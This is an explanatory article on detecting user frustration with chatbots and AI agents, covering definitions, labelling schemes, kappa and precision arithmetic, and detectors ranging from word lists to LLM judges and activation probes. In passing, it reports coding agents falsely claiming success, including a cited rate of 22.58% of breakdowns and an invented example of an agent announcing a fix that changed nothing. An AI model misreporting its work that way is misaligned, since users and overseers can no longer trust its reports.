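# Detecting user frustration from messages as a signal for AI agents: uses and reliability

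## What user frustration is and how it reaches an agent

User frustration detection is the attempt to tell, from what people write to a computer system, whether something is keeping them from getting what they want. Companies apply it to chatbots and to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as booking appointments or editing code. An invented conversation with a clinic's booking agent illustrates the difficulty. A patient writes, "Could I come on Thursday after 6 pm? I work until then." The agent offers Thursday at 3:30. The patient writes, "Thursday after 6 pm please." The agent offers 4:15. The patient writes, "After 6."

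Most readers would call this patient frustrated, yet none of the three messages contains a negative word, and each alone is an ordinary request. The evidence is that the patient keeps repeating the request, the messages get shorter, and the offers in between are useless. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024) give a very similar example from a working booking system and note that software that looks for negative language often misses such cases.

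Research on user frustration is older than language models. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) described an agent they had built to help users recover from frustration. Picard (2005) reported that in a trial with 70 people, the agent's sympathy and apologies reduced frustrated behaviour more than ignoring users or letting them vent. In *Prosody-based automatic detection of annoyance and frustration in human-computer dialog*, Ang, Dhillon and colleagues (2002) tried to detect frustration automatically in phone calls to experimental flight-booking systems, weighting the two classes equally so that guessing would score 50%. The caller's words alone gave 65.6% accuracy. Knowing only whether the caller had repeated or corrected a request gave 69.8%, and a model built mainly on pitch, timing and loudness gave 71.1%. Typed conversations have no pitch or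 loudness, so an agent must rely on the words, which were the weakest of these clues, and on repetition and other user behaviour. More recently, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which programmers let a language model edit their files.

### Frustration and the things people confuse with it

Psychologists have used the word "frustration" both for an obstacle and for the feeling it causes. Dollard and colleagues defined it in 1939 as an event, an interference with behaviour aimed at a goal (quoted in Van Steenburg, Spears and Fabrize, *Point of Purchase or Point of Frustration?*, 2013). In *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), Leonard Berkowitz revised their theory of how frustration leads to aggression. He limited it to interference with a goal that the person expected to reach, and argued that such interference produces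 aggressive impulses only to the degree that it feels bad. Hertzum and Hornbæk, in *Frustration* (2023), read this revision as a shift from the event to the feeling. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues also draw on Berkowitz to define frustration as an emotional state that arises when an obstacle prevents the satisfaction of a need.

For work on agents, it is useful to define frustration as what a user feels when something blocks their goal, whether or not their messages show it. Berkowitz's condition that the person expected to reach the goal also applies. A patient who knows that the clinic closes at five but asks to come at six anyway will probably not mind much if the answer is no.

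Dissatisfaction is a user's judgement that a response failed to meet a need or preference, and it can involve little feeling. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop, marked the result as dissatisfying and typed "SHORTER". The capitals don't show frustration, because the first request was in capitals too. Saito and colleagues count dissatisfaction as an emotional reaction, but the user's mark shows only that the reply fell short, and a person can want a shorter text without being upset.

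Hostility consists of insults, threats or cruelty directed at the agent. A user can be hostile before the agent has had a chance to fail, as in the opening message "Morning, you worthless tin can, what is the capital of Mongolia?"

Sentiment analysis automatically classifies the text itself as positive, negative or neutral, so the result can differ from how the user feels about the agent. "Correct the spelling: the soup was vile and the waiter was rude" will come out negative, although the person typing it may be content with the agent. A frustrated user may write "Great, now both files are gone," which will come out positive.

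Studies of conversation logs often count pushback rather than frustration. Pushback is a user message that corrects, rejects or reports a failure of the agent's work. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates programmers from recorded sessions, labels pushback based on what the person wrote and what the agent had just done, and tone alone is not enough. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found pushback in 45.7% of turns with coding agents, yet an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to label or score conversations) gave 87.5% of the same sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Much of that pushback is probably steering rather than frustration. "Friction" is a broader category still. In *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an automatic screen for any breakdown, difficulty or misalignment flagged 49.7% of about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's model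 Claude. The study used a separate label for whether the friction turned out to be productive.

### From a failure to an action

User frustration reaches an agent in several steps: the agent fails, the user feels something, some of the feeling shows in text or behaviour, a detector labels it, and someone acts on the label. A detector is any rule or model that outputs a frustration label or score for a message or conversation. This process loses real cases of frustration at every step and also picks up false ones.

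An agent's failure does not always frustrate the user. The user may not notice it, particularly when the agent wrongly reports success. Tang and colleagues found such inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the breakdowns they collected, which included only those that came to light because a developer objected. Other users notice a failure but tolerate it. Ang and colleagues judged callers who were not native speakers to be much more tolerant of system failures, because their calls were longer and they showed little frustration. Frustration also depends on circumstances. In a study of 144 computer users that Hertzum and Hornbæk summarise, factors such as the importance of the task and the time lost explained 16% of the variation in frustration at a single incident, while age, sex and education explained almost none. Having had the same problem before may add to the frustration. Hertzum and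 Hornbæk had 234 people log their frustrations during an hour of computer use, and 84% of the episodes had happened to them before.

Users can also be frustrated by something the agent did not cause. The clinic may have no evening appointments, in which case the booking agent's only mistake, if it made one, was not telling the user.

Much of what people feel when frustrated stays out of their messages. Van Steenburg and colleagues asked 110 students to imagine a supermarket self-checkout at which they could not pay. Of these, 79 looked for a way round the obstacle or calmly dropped the errand. The other 31 gave up in resignation, and only 7 of them expressed anger. An imagined checkout differs greatly from a real conversation with an agent, so the proportions may not carry over, but the behaviour probably does. Someone who persists with an agent restates the request, while someone who gives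 up closes the window without leaving a message. Programmers can also fix the code themselves. Tang and colleagues left such silent rejections out of their study because they don't appear in chat logs.

Speech loses still more when software transcribes it. Michael (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, examined 30 calls between patients and a clinical voice agent, in which annotators had marked 39 one-word turns as frustrated. Five language models working from the transcript each caught three or four of the 39. Giving models the audio does not yet reliably solve the problem. Michael found no clear gain from audio when the instructions were the same for both inputs. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models on synthetic speech, and none reported mild frustration in the voice unless the words also expressed it.

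The detector also makes errors. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues found that sentiment and emotion models mistook the system's "I'm sorry" for an expression of the user's feelings. Every method they tried had trouble with users who repeatedly said "no" to time slots only because the times did not suit them. Language models can also report complaints that nobody made. In the study by Tang and colleagues, a first pass with GPT-5.4 produced 29,896 supposed breakdowns between developer and agent, and a second pass, which checked each one against the quoted evidence, kept 16,118. In a recurring error among the discarded cases, the model had flagged departures from its own standard for good agent behaviour when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction.

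An agent can't choose a response from a frustration label alone, even a correct one, because the label doesn't include the cause. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* records causes separately, including vague requests by the user, false statements by the model, and limits on what the model can do. In the booking example, apologizing and then offering 4:45 would make things worse, and transferring the user to the receptionist would help only if the receptionist has an evening slot to offer.

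### What people do with the label

There are four main uses:

- The agent can adjust its reply, for instance by going back to the original request or asking what it got wrong.
- It can stop, or transfer the conversation to a person (a handoff), which is what Ang and colleagues had in mind for angry callers.
- The company can monitor its product by counting frustrated conversations and looking for the failures behind them.
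- Developers can train a model on the labels or on related ones. Baumann and colleagues suggest their session-success ratings as a signal for reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the signal is used. A false alarm that triggers a handoff takes up an employee's time. In a weekly count, false alarms do little harm as long as their rate stays steady. In training, they can teach the model to avoid something users never objected to.

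### How to read the accuracy figures

Suppose that 20 of 100 conversations involve a frustrated user, and that a detector flags 22 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Not frustrated | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly frustrated, 14 of 22 or 64%. Recall is the share of truly frustrated cases that the detector flags, 14 of 20 or 70%. Specificity is the share of non-frustrated cases that it leaves unflagged, 72 of 80 or 90%. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 in this example. It drops towards zero if either precision or recall does. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 86%, only 6 percentage points higher than a detector that never flags anyone would score.

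Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly frustrated, so a precision figure without its base rate is of little use to anyone who wants to run the detector elsewhere. The table's invented base rate of 20% is close to the figure in Saito and colleagues' English data, where 17.8% of user messages followed a reply that the user had marked as dissatisfying. Ang and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, chose "annoyed" for 7.62% of their labels and "frustrated" for only 0.72%, partly because the callers were not planning real trips. If the detector in the table kept its recall and specificity at a base rate of 0.72%, 10,000 utterances would yield about 50 correct flags and 993 false ones, a precision of just under 5%.

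The table also takes for granted that somebody knows which 20 users were frustrated. Usually annotators decide, and they disagree. The standard measure of their agreement is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can be calculated from the table by treating its rows as one annotator's labels and its columns as another's. The two agree on 14 + 72 = 86 of the 100 conversations. If each had assigned the same number of each label at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.20 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.78 = 66.8% of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, kappa is then (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668), or 0.58. Ang and colleagues got 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.47, even after they merged "annoyed" with "frustrated". Training the annotators more did not help,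 and the researchers attributed the disagreement to the task.

Tang and colleagues reported percentage agreement instead of kappa because a severe imbalance between classes can make kappa low even when annotators agree at high rates. Suppose two annotators each flag 5 conversations in 100 as frustrated, and only 2 of these are the same. They agree on 94% of the conversations, mostly because there are 92 that neither flagged, and kappa is 0.37. The low kappa seems fair in this case, since they agreed on only 2 of the 8 conversations that either of them flagged.

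## Deciding what to label and whose judgement counts

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires labelled conversations. Labelling them involves deciding how much text gets a single label, which labels to choose from, and who assigns them. The same conversation can count as frustrated or not depending on those decisions.

### Message, turn or whole conversation

The units commonly labelled are, from smallest to largest, a single user message, a turn (a message and the agent's response to it), and the whole conversation. An agent that has to change its approach while the user is still there needs labels on messages. A label on the whole conversation comes too late for that, but it is good enough for a weekly count.

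Hernandez Caralt and colleagues labelled whole conversations. Three in-house experts gave a yes-or-no frustration label to each of 270 booking negotiations and 285 conversations with an automated receptionist from one week of real use. The researchers had considered simpler signals, such as hang-ups and requests for a live operator, but decided against them because a frustrated user may stay on the line and a user may hang up for other reasons. One label per conversation doesn't show when the trouble started or whether the agent fixed it. A user who snaps at the agent in the second message and thanks it in the tenth can get the same label as one who gives up.

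Labelling a single message still requires context. The clinic patient's "After 6." means little to someone who hasn't read the earlier messages. For *EmoWOZ*, Feng, Lubis and colleagues (2021) paid crowd workers to label emotions in conversations about hotels, trains and other bookings, and showed them the dialogue up to each message. Baumann and colleagues gave the model that labelled pushback the full transcript before each message. Context matters partly because, as See and Manning (2021) found, some kinds of dissatisfaction with a dialogue system depend on earlier dissatisfaction that the system had not addressed.

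The unit also changes the base rate. If 5% of user messages showed frustration and these were scattered at random, 46% of conversations with twelve user messages would contain at least one. Frustration probably clusters in fewer conversations, so the actual share would be lower.

### Four sets of labels

The yes-or-no label is the simplest scheme and also the vaguest. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues asked language models to apply it by looking for signs such as insults, complaints, requests repeated because the system failed, long conversations with no result, and general dissatisfaction without hostility. A "yes" can therefore mean frustration, dissatisfaction or hostility, and the only way to tell which is to reread the conversation.

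Feng and colleagues sort emotions by what caused them, whether they are positive or negative, and whether the user is polite. They ended up with six emotions plus "neutral". "Dissatisfied" is a polite negative reaction to the operator's suggestion or mistake, and "abusive" is an insult from a user whose goal the operator has not met. "Fearful" is broader than its name, since it includes sadness and disappointment about events. If the clinic simply had no evening appointments, the patient's disappointment would belong there. (The remaining emotions are "satisfied", "excited" and "apologetic".)

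Separating the agent's mistakes from bad news is useful, but annotators sometimes confused the two. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who reacts badly when told that no tourist attraction fits their criteria. The cause could be the lack of a match or the operator's failure to suggest an alternative. The scheme also has no label for unprovoked insults, such as one user's opening message, "Morning, you worthless tin can".

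Baumann and colleagues label how a message responds to the agent's work, not how the user feels. In a correction, the user supplies missing information or changes the direction. In a rejection, the user refuses or reverts the work without saying what to do instead, and in a failure report, the user says that something is broken. All other messages are labelled non-pushback. Changes of mind count as corrections, so "on second thought, skip the tests" is pushback even if the agent has done everything right.

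Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, look for comments on the model's last response. They have four negative types:

- repeat or rephrase, where the user makes the same request again;
- make aware with correction, where the user points out an error and gives information about it or how to fix it;
- make aware without correction, where the user only says that the response is wrong;
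- ask for clarification, where the user asks for something the response should have contained.

A fifth type covers praise and thanks. The researchers wanted labels that a reader could assign from the text with little interpretation. They left out users who notice an error and carry on, because those messages contain no feedback.

### One conversation under all four

In the invented conversation below, a developer asks a coding agent for a way to export a table of orders and writes six messages. The last three columns show each message's labels under the published definitions.

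| | What the agent had just done | What the developer wrote | Emotion | Pushback | Feedback type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing yet | "Add a button that exports the orders as CSV." | Neutral | None | None |
| 2 | Added the button | "Actually, make it Excel instead." | Neutral | Correction | None |
| 3 | Switched to Excel | "Does that keep the date format?" | Neutral | None | Ask for clarification |
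| 4 | Answered that it does | "The dates come out as plain numbers." | Neutral or dissatisfied | Failure report | Make aware with correction |
| 5 | Announced a fix that changed nothing | "The dates come out as plain numbers." | Dissatisfied | Failure report | Repeat or rephrase |
| 6 | Rewrote the whole export | "Undo that, you idiot. I'll do it myself." | Abusive | Rejection | Make aware without correction |

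Under the yes-or-no scheme the whole conversation gets one label, "frustrated", because of the repetition in message 5 and the insult in message 6.

Message 2 is pushback, but the agent did what the developer had asked, so the message isn't feedback on an error and the developer has no reason to be frustrated. Message 3 is the reverse case. Baumann and colleagues treat a question as a normal next step, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat it as a hint that the last answer was incomplete. Messages 4 and 5 have identical wording, but the feedback type changes because the developer is repeating the message. Only the emotion label picks up the hostility in message 6. A company that counted pushback would report four problem messages out of six, and one that counted negative emotions would report two or three.

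Annotators seem to agree more about what a message does than about what its writer feels. Two of the researchers behind the pushback categories independently labelled 90 messages and reached a kappa of 0.83. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators reached 0.65 on whether feedback was present, and when both found feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time. Feng and colleagues had three workers label each dialogue for emotion and got a kappa of 0.60. The workers had passed a qualification test, and hidden questions checked their work. Kappa was lower, at 0.47, for dialogues between a user and a machine. The researchers attribute this to people showing less emotion to a machine that won't react to it, which meant annotators had to infer the emotion from repetitions and misunderstandings. The three experts who applied the yes-or-no frustration label reached 0.48.

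This comparison is loose because the conversations differ and the pushback annotators had refined their instructions together on ten examples before they started. But a similar gap appears within that project. When annotators rated the success of whole sessions from 0 to 100, they ranked the sessions similarly (a rank correlation of 0.76) but often gave different scores (an agreement of only 0.50, where 1 is perfect).

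### Asking the user or asking a reader

All the labels so far are third-party labels, which an annotator or a model assigns after reading the conversation. Self-report labels come from the user instead. A reader can usually judge pushback and hostility well enough, since a request to undo the agent's work, for example, is visible in the message. But users know things about their own frustration that no reader can see.

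Saito and colleagues cite four studies (Truong et al., 2012; Kajiwara et al., 2021; Komatani et al., 2023; Numaya et al., 2025) as evidence that the emotions annotators perceive often don't match the ones people have. They don't say how often, and a figure from one kind of conversation might not hold for another. Evidence from typed conversations with a language model is more relevant here, and some of it comes from a dataset built from users' own judgements in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (Kim, Lee et al., 2024).

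The watch-shop conversation, whose user marked the profile text as dissatisfying, comes from that dataset. Saito and colleagues followed the same procedure to collect Japanese conversations. They recruited native speakers through a crowdsourcing site, gave them written instructions, and had them share their ChatGPT conversations and label their own dissatisfaction. The task took about ten minutes and paid 205 yen. They collected 26 conversations with 192 user messages, 50 of which followed a reply the user had marked as dissatisfying. The English part of the original dataset is larger, with 107 usable conversations and 824 messages.

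Two of the conversations show how a reader can misjudge satisfaction in either direction. In one, the user asked ChatGPT for ten more unusual uses for a brick, received them, and then typed "5 more". The user had marked the list as dissatisfying, though most readers would think they were satisfied. In the other, a Japanese user asked about a programme on terrestrial television, got a list of streaming services, and replied that no, they meant the one currently airing. That message is clearly a correction by the definitions above, and a reader would probably label the user dissatisfied, but the user had not marked the list as dissatisfying.

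Saito and colleagues had GPT-5.1 identify the dissatisfied messages from their text alone, and it did only modestly better than chance. This suggests that much of the dissatisfaction these users reported is hard to detect in what they typed next, although a test of one model doesn't show how well people would do on the same messages.

Self-report labels also have weaknesses. Kim and colleagues' users judged ChatGPT's replies, so Saito and colleagues labelled user messages by applying each mark to the user's next message. Marks on the last reply of a conversation were dropped because no message followed, so the labels miss users who were dissatisfied and left. Saito and colleagues also treated every unmarked reply as acceptable, although a user may not have bothered to mark it. People looking back over a conversation may judge a reply more harshly or more kindly than they did at the time.

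Above all, these users reported dissatisfaction rather than frustration. A direct test of frustration detection would ask users, at several points in a real task, whether something was blocking them and how they felt about it. These questions would interrupt the task and could themselves annoy users. A company could limit the interruptions by asking only a small random sample of users, then use their answers to check readers' labels.

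### What a kappa of 0.48 does to an accuracy figure

Most published accuracy figures rest on third-party labels, and disagreement among annotators limits what those figures can mean. In the data of Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, about a third of the conversations ended up with the label "frustrated". At that rate, a kappa of 0.48 implies that two annotators gave the same label to about 77% of conversations:

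chance agreement = 0.33² + 0.67² = 0.56

observed agreement = 0.56 + 0.48 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.77

If each user either was or wasn't frustrated, and each annotator independently mislabels 13% of conversations, two annotators will agree in 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of cases, because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. These assumptions therefore fit the observed agreement rate.

In a set of 400 conversations where 100 users were truly frustrated, one annotator would correctly label 87 of those users as frustrated and wrongly label 39 of the other 300, for a total of 126. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 100 frustrated users. Scored against this annotator's labels, it would have an accuracy of 87%, a precision of 87% (87 of 100) and a recall of only 69% (87 of 126), because the annotator's 39 false alarms would count as cases the detector missed.

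Adding annotators makes the labels more accurate. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three would be wrong in about 5% of conversations, and the perfect detector's recall would rise to 87%. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues resolved their disagreements manually, which may have worked better or worse than a vote. A detector could score 100% on labels like these only by reproducing the annotators' mistakes, so when two detectors differ by a point or two, the higher score may only reflect a closer match to the annotators' habits.

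The assumption of independent errors is also too optimistic, because annotators tend to misjudge the same conversations. If a user turns quiet and polite just before giving up, all three annotators may label that user as satisfied, which would raise kappa even though they were all wrong. A high kappa shows that annotators are consistent, but checking whether they are right about the user requires a self-report label.

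Frustration is a matter of degree and people draw the line in different places, so there may be no single correct label for a conversation. Feng and colleagues regard some differences in interpretation as natural for this reason. This is a good reason to keep each annotator's label, so that a conversation which two of three people called frustrated doesn't look the same as a unanimous one. But a detector that outputs yes or no still needs a line somewhere, and its measured accuracy depends on whose line the evaluators use.

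### Which labels suit which use

Pushback categories and feedback types are more useful than an emotion label to an agent deciding how to adjust its next reply, because they suggest how to fix the problem. A correction contains the change the user wants, and a failure report is a reason to test the work again before claiming another fix.

A yes-or-no frustration label works better for handoff, which depends more on the user's state than on the content of the last message. Annotators would have to assign the label at each message using only the conversation up to that point, because the agent won't have seen later messages when it decides. Abuse should have its own label. Feng and colleagues separated it from dissatisfaction because the two call for very different responses. A company may want to transfer a stuck customer to an employee without also transferring everyone who swears at the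 agent.

The pushback categories are useful for tracking a product over time because annotators can apply them consistently and a failure report often leads directly to a defect. Corrections are harder to interpret because some follow the agent's mistakes and others follow users' changes of mind. A rise in corrections may mean only that people are giving the agent more open-ended work. The categories also don't measure how users feel, so a company that wants to report on frustration would need to ask some users.

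For training, "make aware with correction" is the most informative feedback type because the user has supplied part of the right answer, but the correction may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make all pasta vegan would serve most people worse. The researchers therefore used a language model to label whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and 47.9% was labelled as applying to everyone. A person who checked 165 of these labels agreed with 86.1% of them. Developers who train a general model on complaints need this extra label, while those who adapt an agent to a single user can keep corrections that apply only to that user.

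## Building a detector

### Word lists

The simplest detector flags any message that contains a word from a list. The booking system that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues studied used a list of profanity, insults and words for negative emotions, and a single match marked the whole conversation as frustrated.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains a similar list, which became public at the end of March 2026 when Anthropic accidentally released the program's source code. The list is a regular expression, a pattern used to search text. Readers posted it under Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026). It matches abbreviations such as "wtf" and "omfg", the words "horrible" and "awful", and phrases such as "this sucks", "so frustrating" and "damn it". Some words match only in combination, such as "useless", which must follow a particular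 swear word. The pattern matches only whole words, so "awful" doesn't match inside "lawful".

Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the leak, explained this choice in Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, saying that a regular expression costs practically nothing to run, while checking every message with a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. Kim also believes that the result is only a product metric and doesn't change the agent's replies. This is an outsider's reading, since the leaked code contains no explanation of the list's purpose, according to the PCWorld article quoted by Slashdot, and Anthropic did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment.

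The pattern misses "After 6." and "Great, now both files are gone". It also misses "Undo that, you idiot", because "idiot" isn't on the list. Adding the word would fix that, but no list of negative words can catch a patient who keeps typing "Thursday after 6 pm". The pattern also flags messages from happy users, such as "wtf! It is working!", an example from a Slashdot reader. A request to fix "this awful indentation" would match too, although the user may be talking about their own code.

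### Sentiment and emotion classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of relying on a list. Developers usually take a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and train it further on texts with sentiment or emotion labels. The model outputs a probability for every class for each new text, and the developer decides which classes count as frustration. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues counted every negative label from a sentiment model. They also tried two emotion models, counting "anger" and "disgust" from one and "dissatisfied" and "abusive" from the other. Running a small classifier costs far less than calling a large language model, and the classifier can recognise insults that a list omits.

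A classifier that reads a whole conversation as a single block of text gives the block one label, so it can mistake the agent's words for signs of user frustration. If an agent writes "I'm sorry, that slot has gone" three times and the user answers "Friday is fine", the negative phrases all belong to the agent. In the data of Hernandez Caralt and colleagues, users contributed an average of only 7.8 tokens (words or pieces of words) per conversation, so the agent's words probably made up most of what the classifier read. The sentiment model correctly left 72% of the non-frustrated conversations unflagged when it read only the user's last message, but only 11% when it read the whole conversation.

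Deleting the agent's messages solves the apology problem, but it also removes the offers of 3:30 and 4:15, which show that the user's reply "After 6." is a complaint. Further training on conversations from the same booking system might help, as the researchers suggest, but a company would have to repeat it whenever the agent took on a new kind of task.

### Measuring repetition and length

A program can also measure the repetition directly. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues calculated ten features of each conversation and gave them to a simple classifier. Four were the length of the user's messages, the length of the system's replies, the length of the conversation and the number of turns. The other six came from applying two measures of similarity to consecutive user messages, consecutive system replies, and each user message paired with the reply before it.

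One of these measures, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words that two messages share by the number of distinct words in the two together. For the clinic patient and for a user who calmly turns down two time slots, it gives:

| Consecutive user messages | Shared words | Distinct words | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could I come on Thursday after 6 pm? I work until then." / "Thursday after 6 pm please." | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
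| "Thursday after 6 pm please." / "After 6." | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| "No." / "No." | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The calm user scores highest, which helps explain why people who repeatedly refuse time slots cause false alarms. The Jaccard index also misses rewording, since "After 6." and "Only evenings work for me" share no words. The other measure therefore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

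These features take little compute, but the classifier needs labelled conversations to learn how to weight them, preferably from the system it will monitor. Near-repetitions made up 8% of user messages in the real booking data and 2.1% in EmoWOZ, so a classifier trained on EmoWOZ would have seen them much less often. Even with real training data, this detector missed more than half of the frustrated conversations. Averaging may be part of the reason, because one repeated request at the end of a long, smooth conversation barely changes the average.

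### LLM judges

An LLM judge follows written instructions, so it needs no training on labelled conversations. The prompt that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues used has four parts:

- The task description explains what frustration is and lists signs of it, including signs that involve no negative language.
- The domain description explains what the agent is for and what normally happens in its conversations. For the booking agent, it mentions that some back and forth over time slots is expected.
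- The history contains the conversation, with every line marked as the user's or the system's. The judge can therefore tell who apologised.
- The output instructions ask for a 1 if the user is frustrated and a 0 otherwise.

The domain description lets developers reduce false alarms without retraining. For example, three refusals in a row are normal when two parties are negotiating a time slot, but would suggest frustration in a password reset. Even with the description, the judges misclassified some long negotiations. They also did poorly on conversations of up to three turns, which contain little context. Adding two labelled examples to the prompt reduced GPT-4o's false alarms, but raised the share of frustrated conversations it missed from 4% to 34%.

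The main drawback is the amount of computation required, especially when an agent needs a verdict during the conversation. Judging a 20-turn conversation once, at the end, means reading 20 turns, while judging it afresh after every turn means reading 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. Reusing the computation for earlier text reduces the extra work.

#### Learning the instructions from rated conversations

Somebody has to choose the signs that go into the prompt. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, argue that instructions written by a person may not match how the users of a particular system behave, and that a few examples can't cover the variety. Their method, Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics (SPUR), extracts the signs from conversations that users have rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.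 It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads each conversation together with its rating and names up to three ways in which the user expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. GPT-4 condenses these into two rubrics, one listing typical signs of satisfaction and the other typical signs of dissatisfaction. The collected signs were too long for a single prompt, so GPT-4 processed them in batches and carried the rubric from each batch into the next.
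3. A scoring prompt gives the model the finished rubrics and a new conversation without a rating, and the model estimates how satisfied the user was.

If the clinic patient gives a thumbs-down, step 1 might produce "the user repeats a time limit after the agent offers times outside it". Step 2 might merge this with similar cases into "the user restates a request that the agent ignored". In step 3, that item would also fit the developer who twice reports that the dates come out as plain numbers.

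The judge can also list the rubric items it applied. A SPUR-style prompt in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) has the judge return the numbers of the matching items in both rubrics, a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a one-sentence reason. A developer who disagrees with a verdict can then check whether an item was too broad or the judge misapplied it.

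In *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)*, Microsoft applied SPUR to Copilot conversations, using rubrics of ten items each. Satisfied users often praised the answer, while dissatisfied ones expressed frustration or changed the subject after a mistake. The learned rubrics improved accuracy only modestly, with an F1 (averaged over the two classes, weighted by size) of 77.4 out of 100, compared with 74.1 for GPT-4 without them. Their greater benefit is probably the explanation they provide. Microsoft's *RUBICON* later extended the approach to conversations between developers and an AI assistant.

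SPUR's rubrics depend heavily on the ratings. Users who click thumbs up or down may express themselves differently from those who never do. Step 1 also shows GPT-4 the rating and asks for an explanation, so GPT-4 may report a sign of dissatisfaction in messages that contain none. Signs can also mean different things in different systems. Lin and colleagues mention follow-up questions as a possible sign of satisfaction, whereas Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for clarification as negative feedback.

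The method was also designed for two classes, so *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) had to treat a range of scores around zero as neutral when comparing it with other methods on data that included neutral users. A company that wants to use SPUR to detect frustration would also need frustration ratings to start from.

### Reading a model's internal activations

Researchers can read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a message, instead of asking an LLM judge for a written verdict. They either train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations or look for a direction in them that corresponds to an emotion.

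*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) used directions in a language model's activations to score the emotions in messages written by AI agents. For each of twelve emotions, GPT-4o wrote 300 short stories about it, and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct read them. To find the direction for an emotion, the researchers averaged LLaMA's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all twelve emotions. They then removed from the result the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral dialogues. A new message's score depends on how far its activations point in that direction.

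This approach might detect feelings that users don't name. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested six models on passages with explicit emotion words and on clinical descriptions without any. Early layers distinguished emotional passages from others, and later layers separated eight kinds of emotion. The labels can be a weak point, however. The probes in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) were trained on labels from a language model, so a high score would show that they reproduce that model's labels, not that they detect what people feel.

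These experiments used agents' messages, prepared passages and machine-labelled text, so they don't show that activations reveal frustration in real users. A direction learned from stories may also respond to emotion in the text regardless of who feels it, and flag a contented user who asks for help with a sad story. If the method worked, it would take very little extra computation for a company that runs its own model, because the model already computes the activations. A company that only receives a model's text output couldn't use the method on that model.

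### Comparing a message with the previous one

A one-word message that would be curt from one person is normal from another. A detector can allow for such differences by comparing each message with the same user's previous one.

Saito and colleagues used anomaly detection, which gives high scores to inputs unlike most others. They converted each pair of consecutive user messages into an embedding and applied several standard methods, including Local Outlier Factor and an autoencoder. Local Outlier Factor checks whether a point lies in a sparser region than its neighbours. An autoencoder compresses each embedding and reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unusual. Comparing the watch-shop user's messages cancels out the capitals they share and leaves the drop from eight words to one.

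Including the previous message helped all of the anomaly detectors, especially those using OpenAI's embeddings, but did not clearly help GPT-5.1 or the small trained classifiers. To find out why, Saito and colleagues compared 30 dissatisfied messages that benefited from the extra context with 24 that scored high with or without it. The 30 averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for the others, and differed more in style from the message before. Short length and a change in style may explain why context helped, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

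A detector can mistake a change of subject for a change of mood. One user followed an explanation of a search function with a single line of code, and GPT-5.1 wrongly labelled the message as dissatisfied when given the agent's reply alongside it. Comparing a message with the user's previous one is impossible for a first message. It may also miss users who were already annoyed in the previous message, or who repeat a complaint in the same style and at the same length. Repetition features are well suited to catching repeated complaints, which is a good reason to use them alongside comparison.

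### Behaviour in agent sessions

Agents that edit files or run programs leave records of what the user did as well as what the user typed. For example, when a user stops Claude Code mid-task, a line recording the interruption appears in the conversation, according to a copy of its instructions that a developer posted on GitHub. Counting these lines requires only a text search. A user may interrupt because the agent is deleting the wrong folder or because they have just remembered another requirement, so the count is useful only when combined with the surrounding messages.

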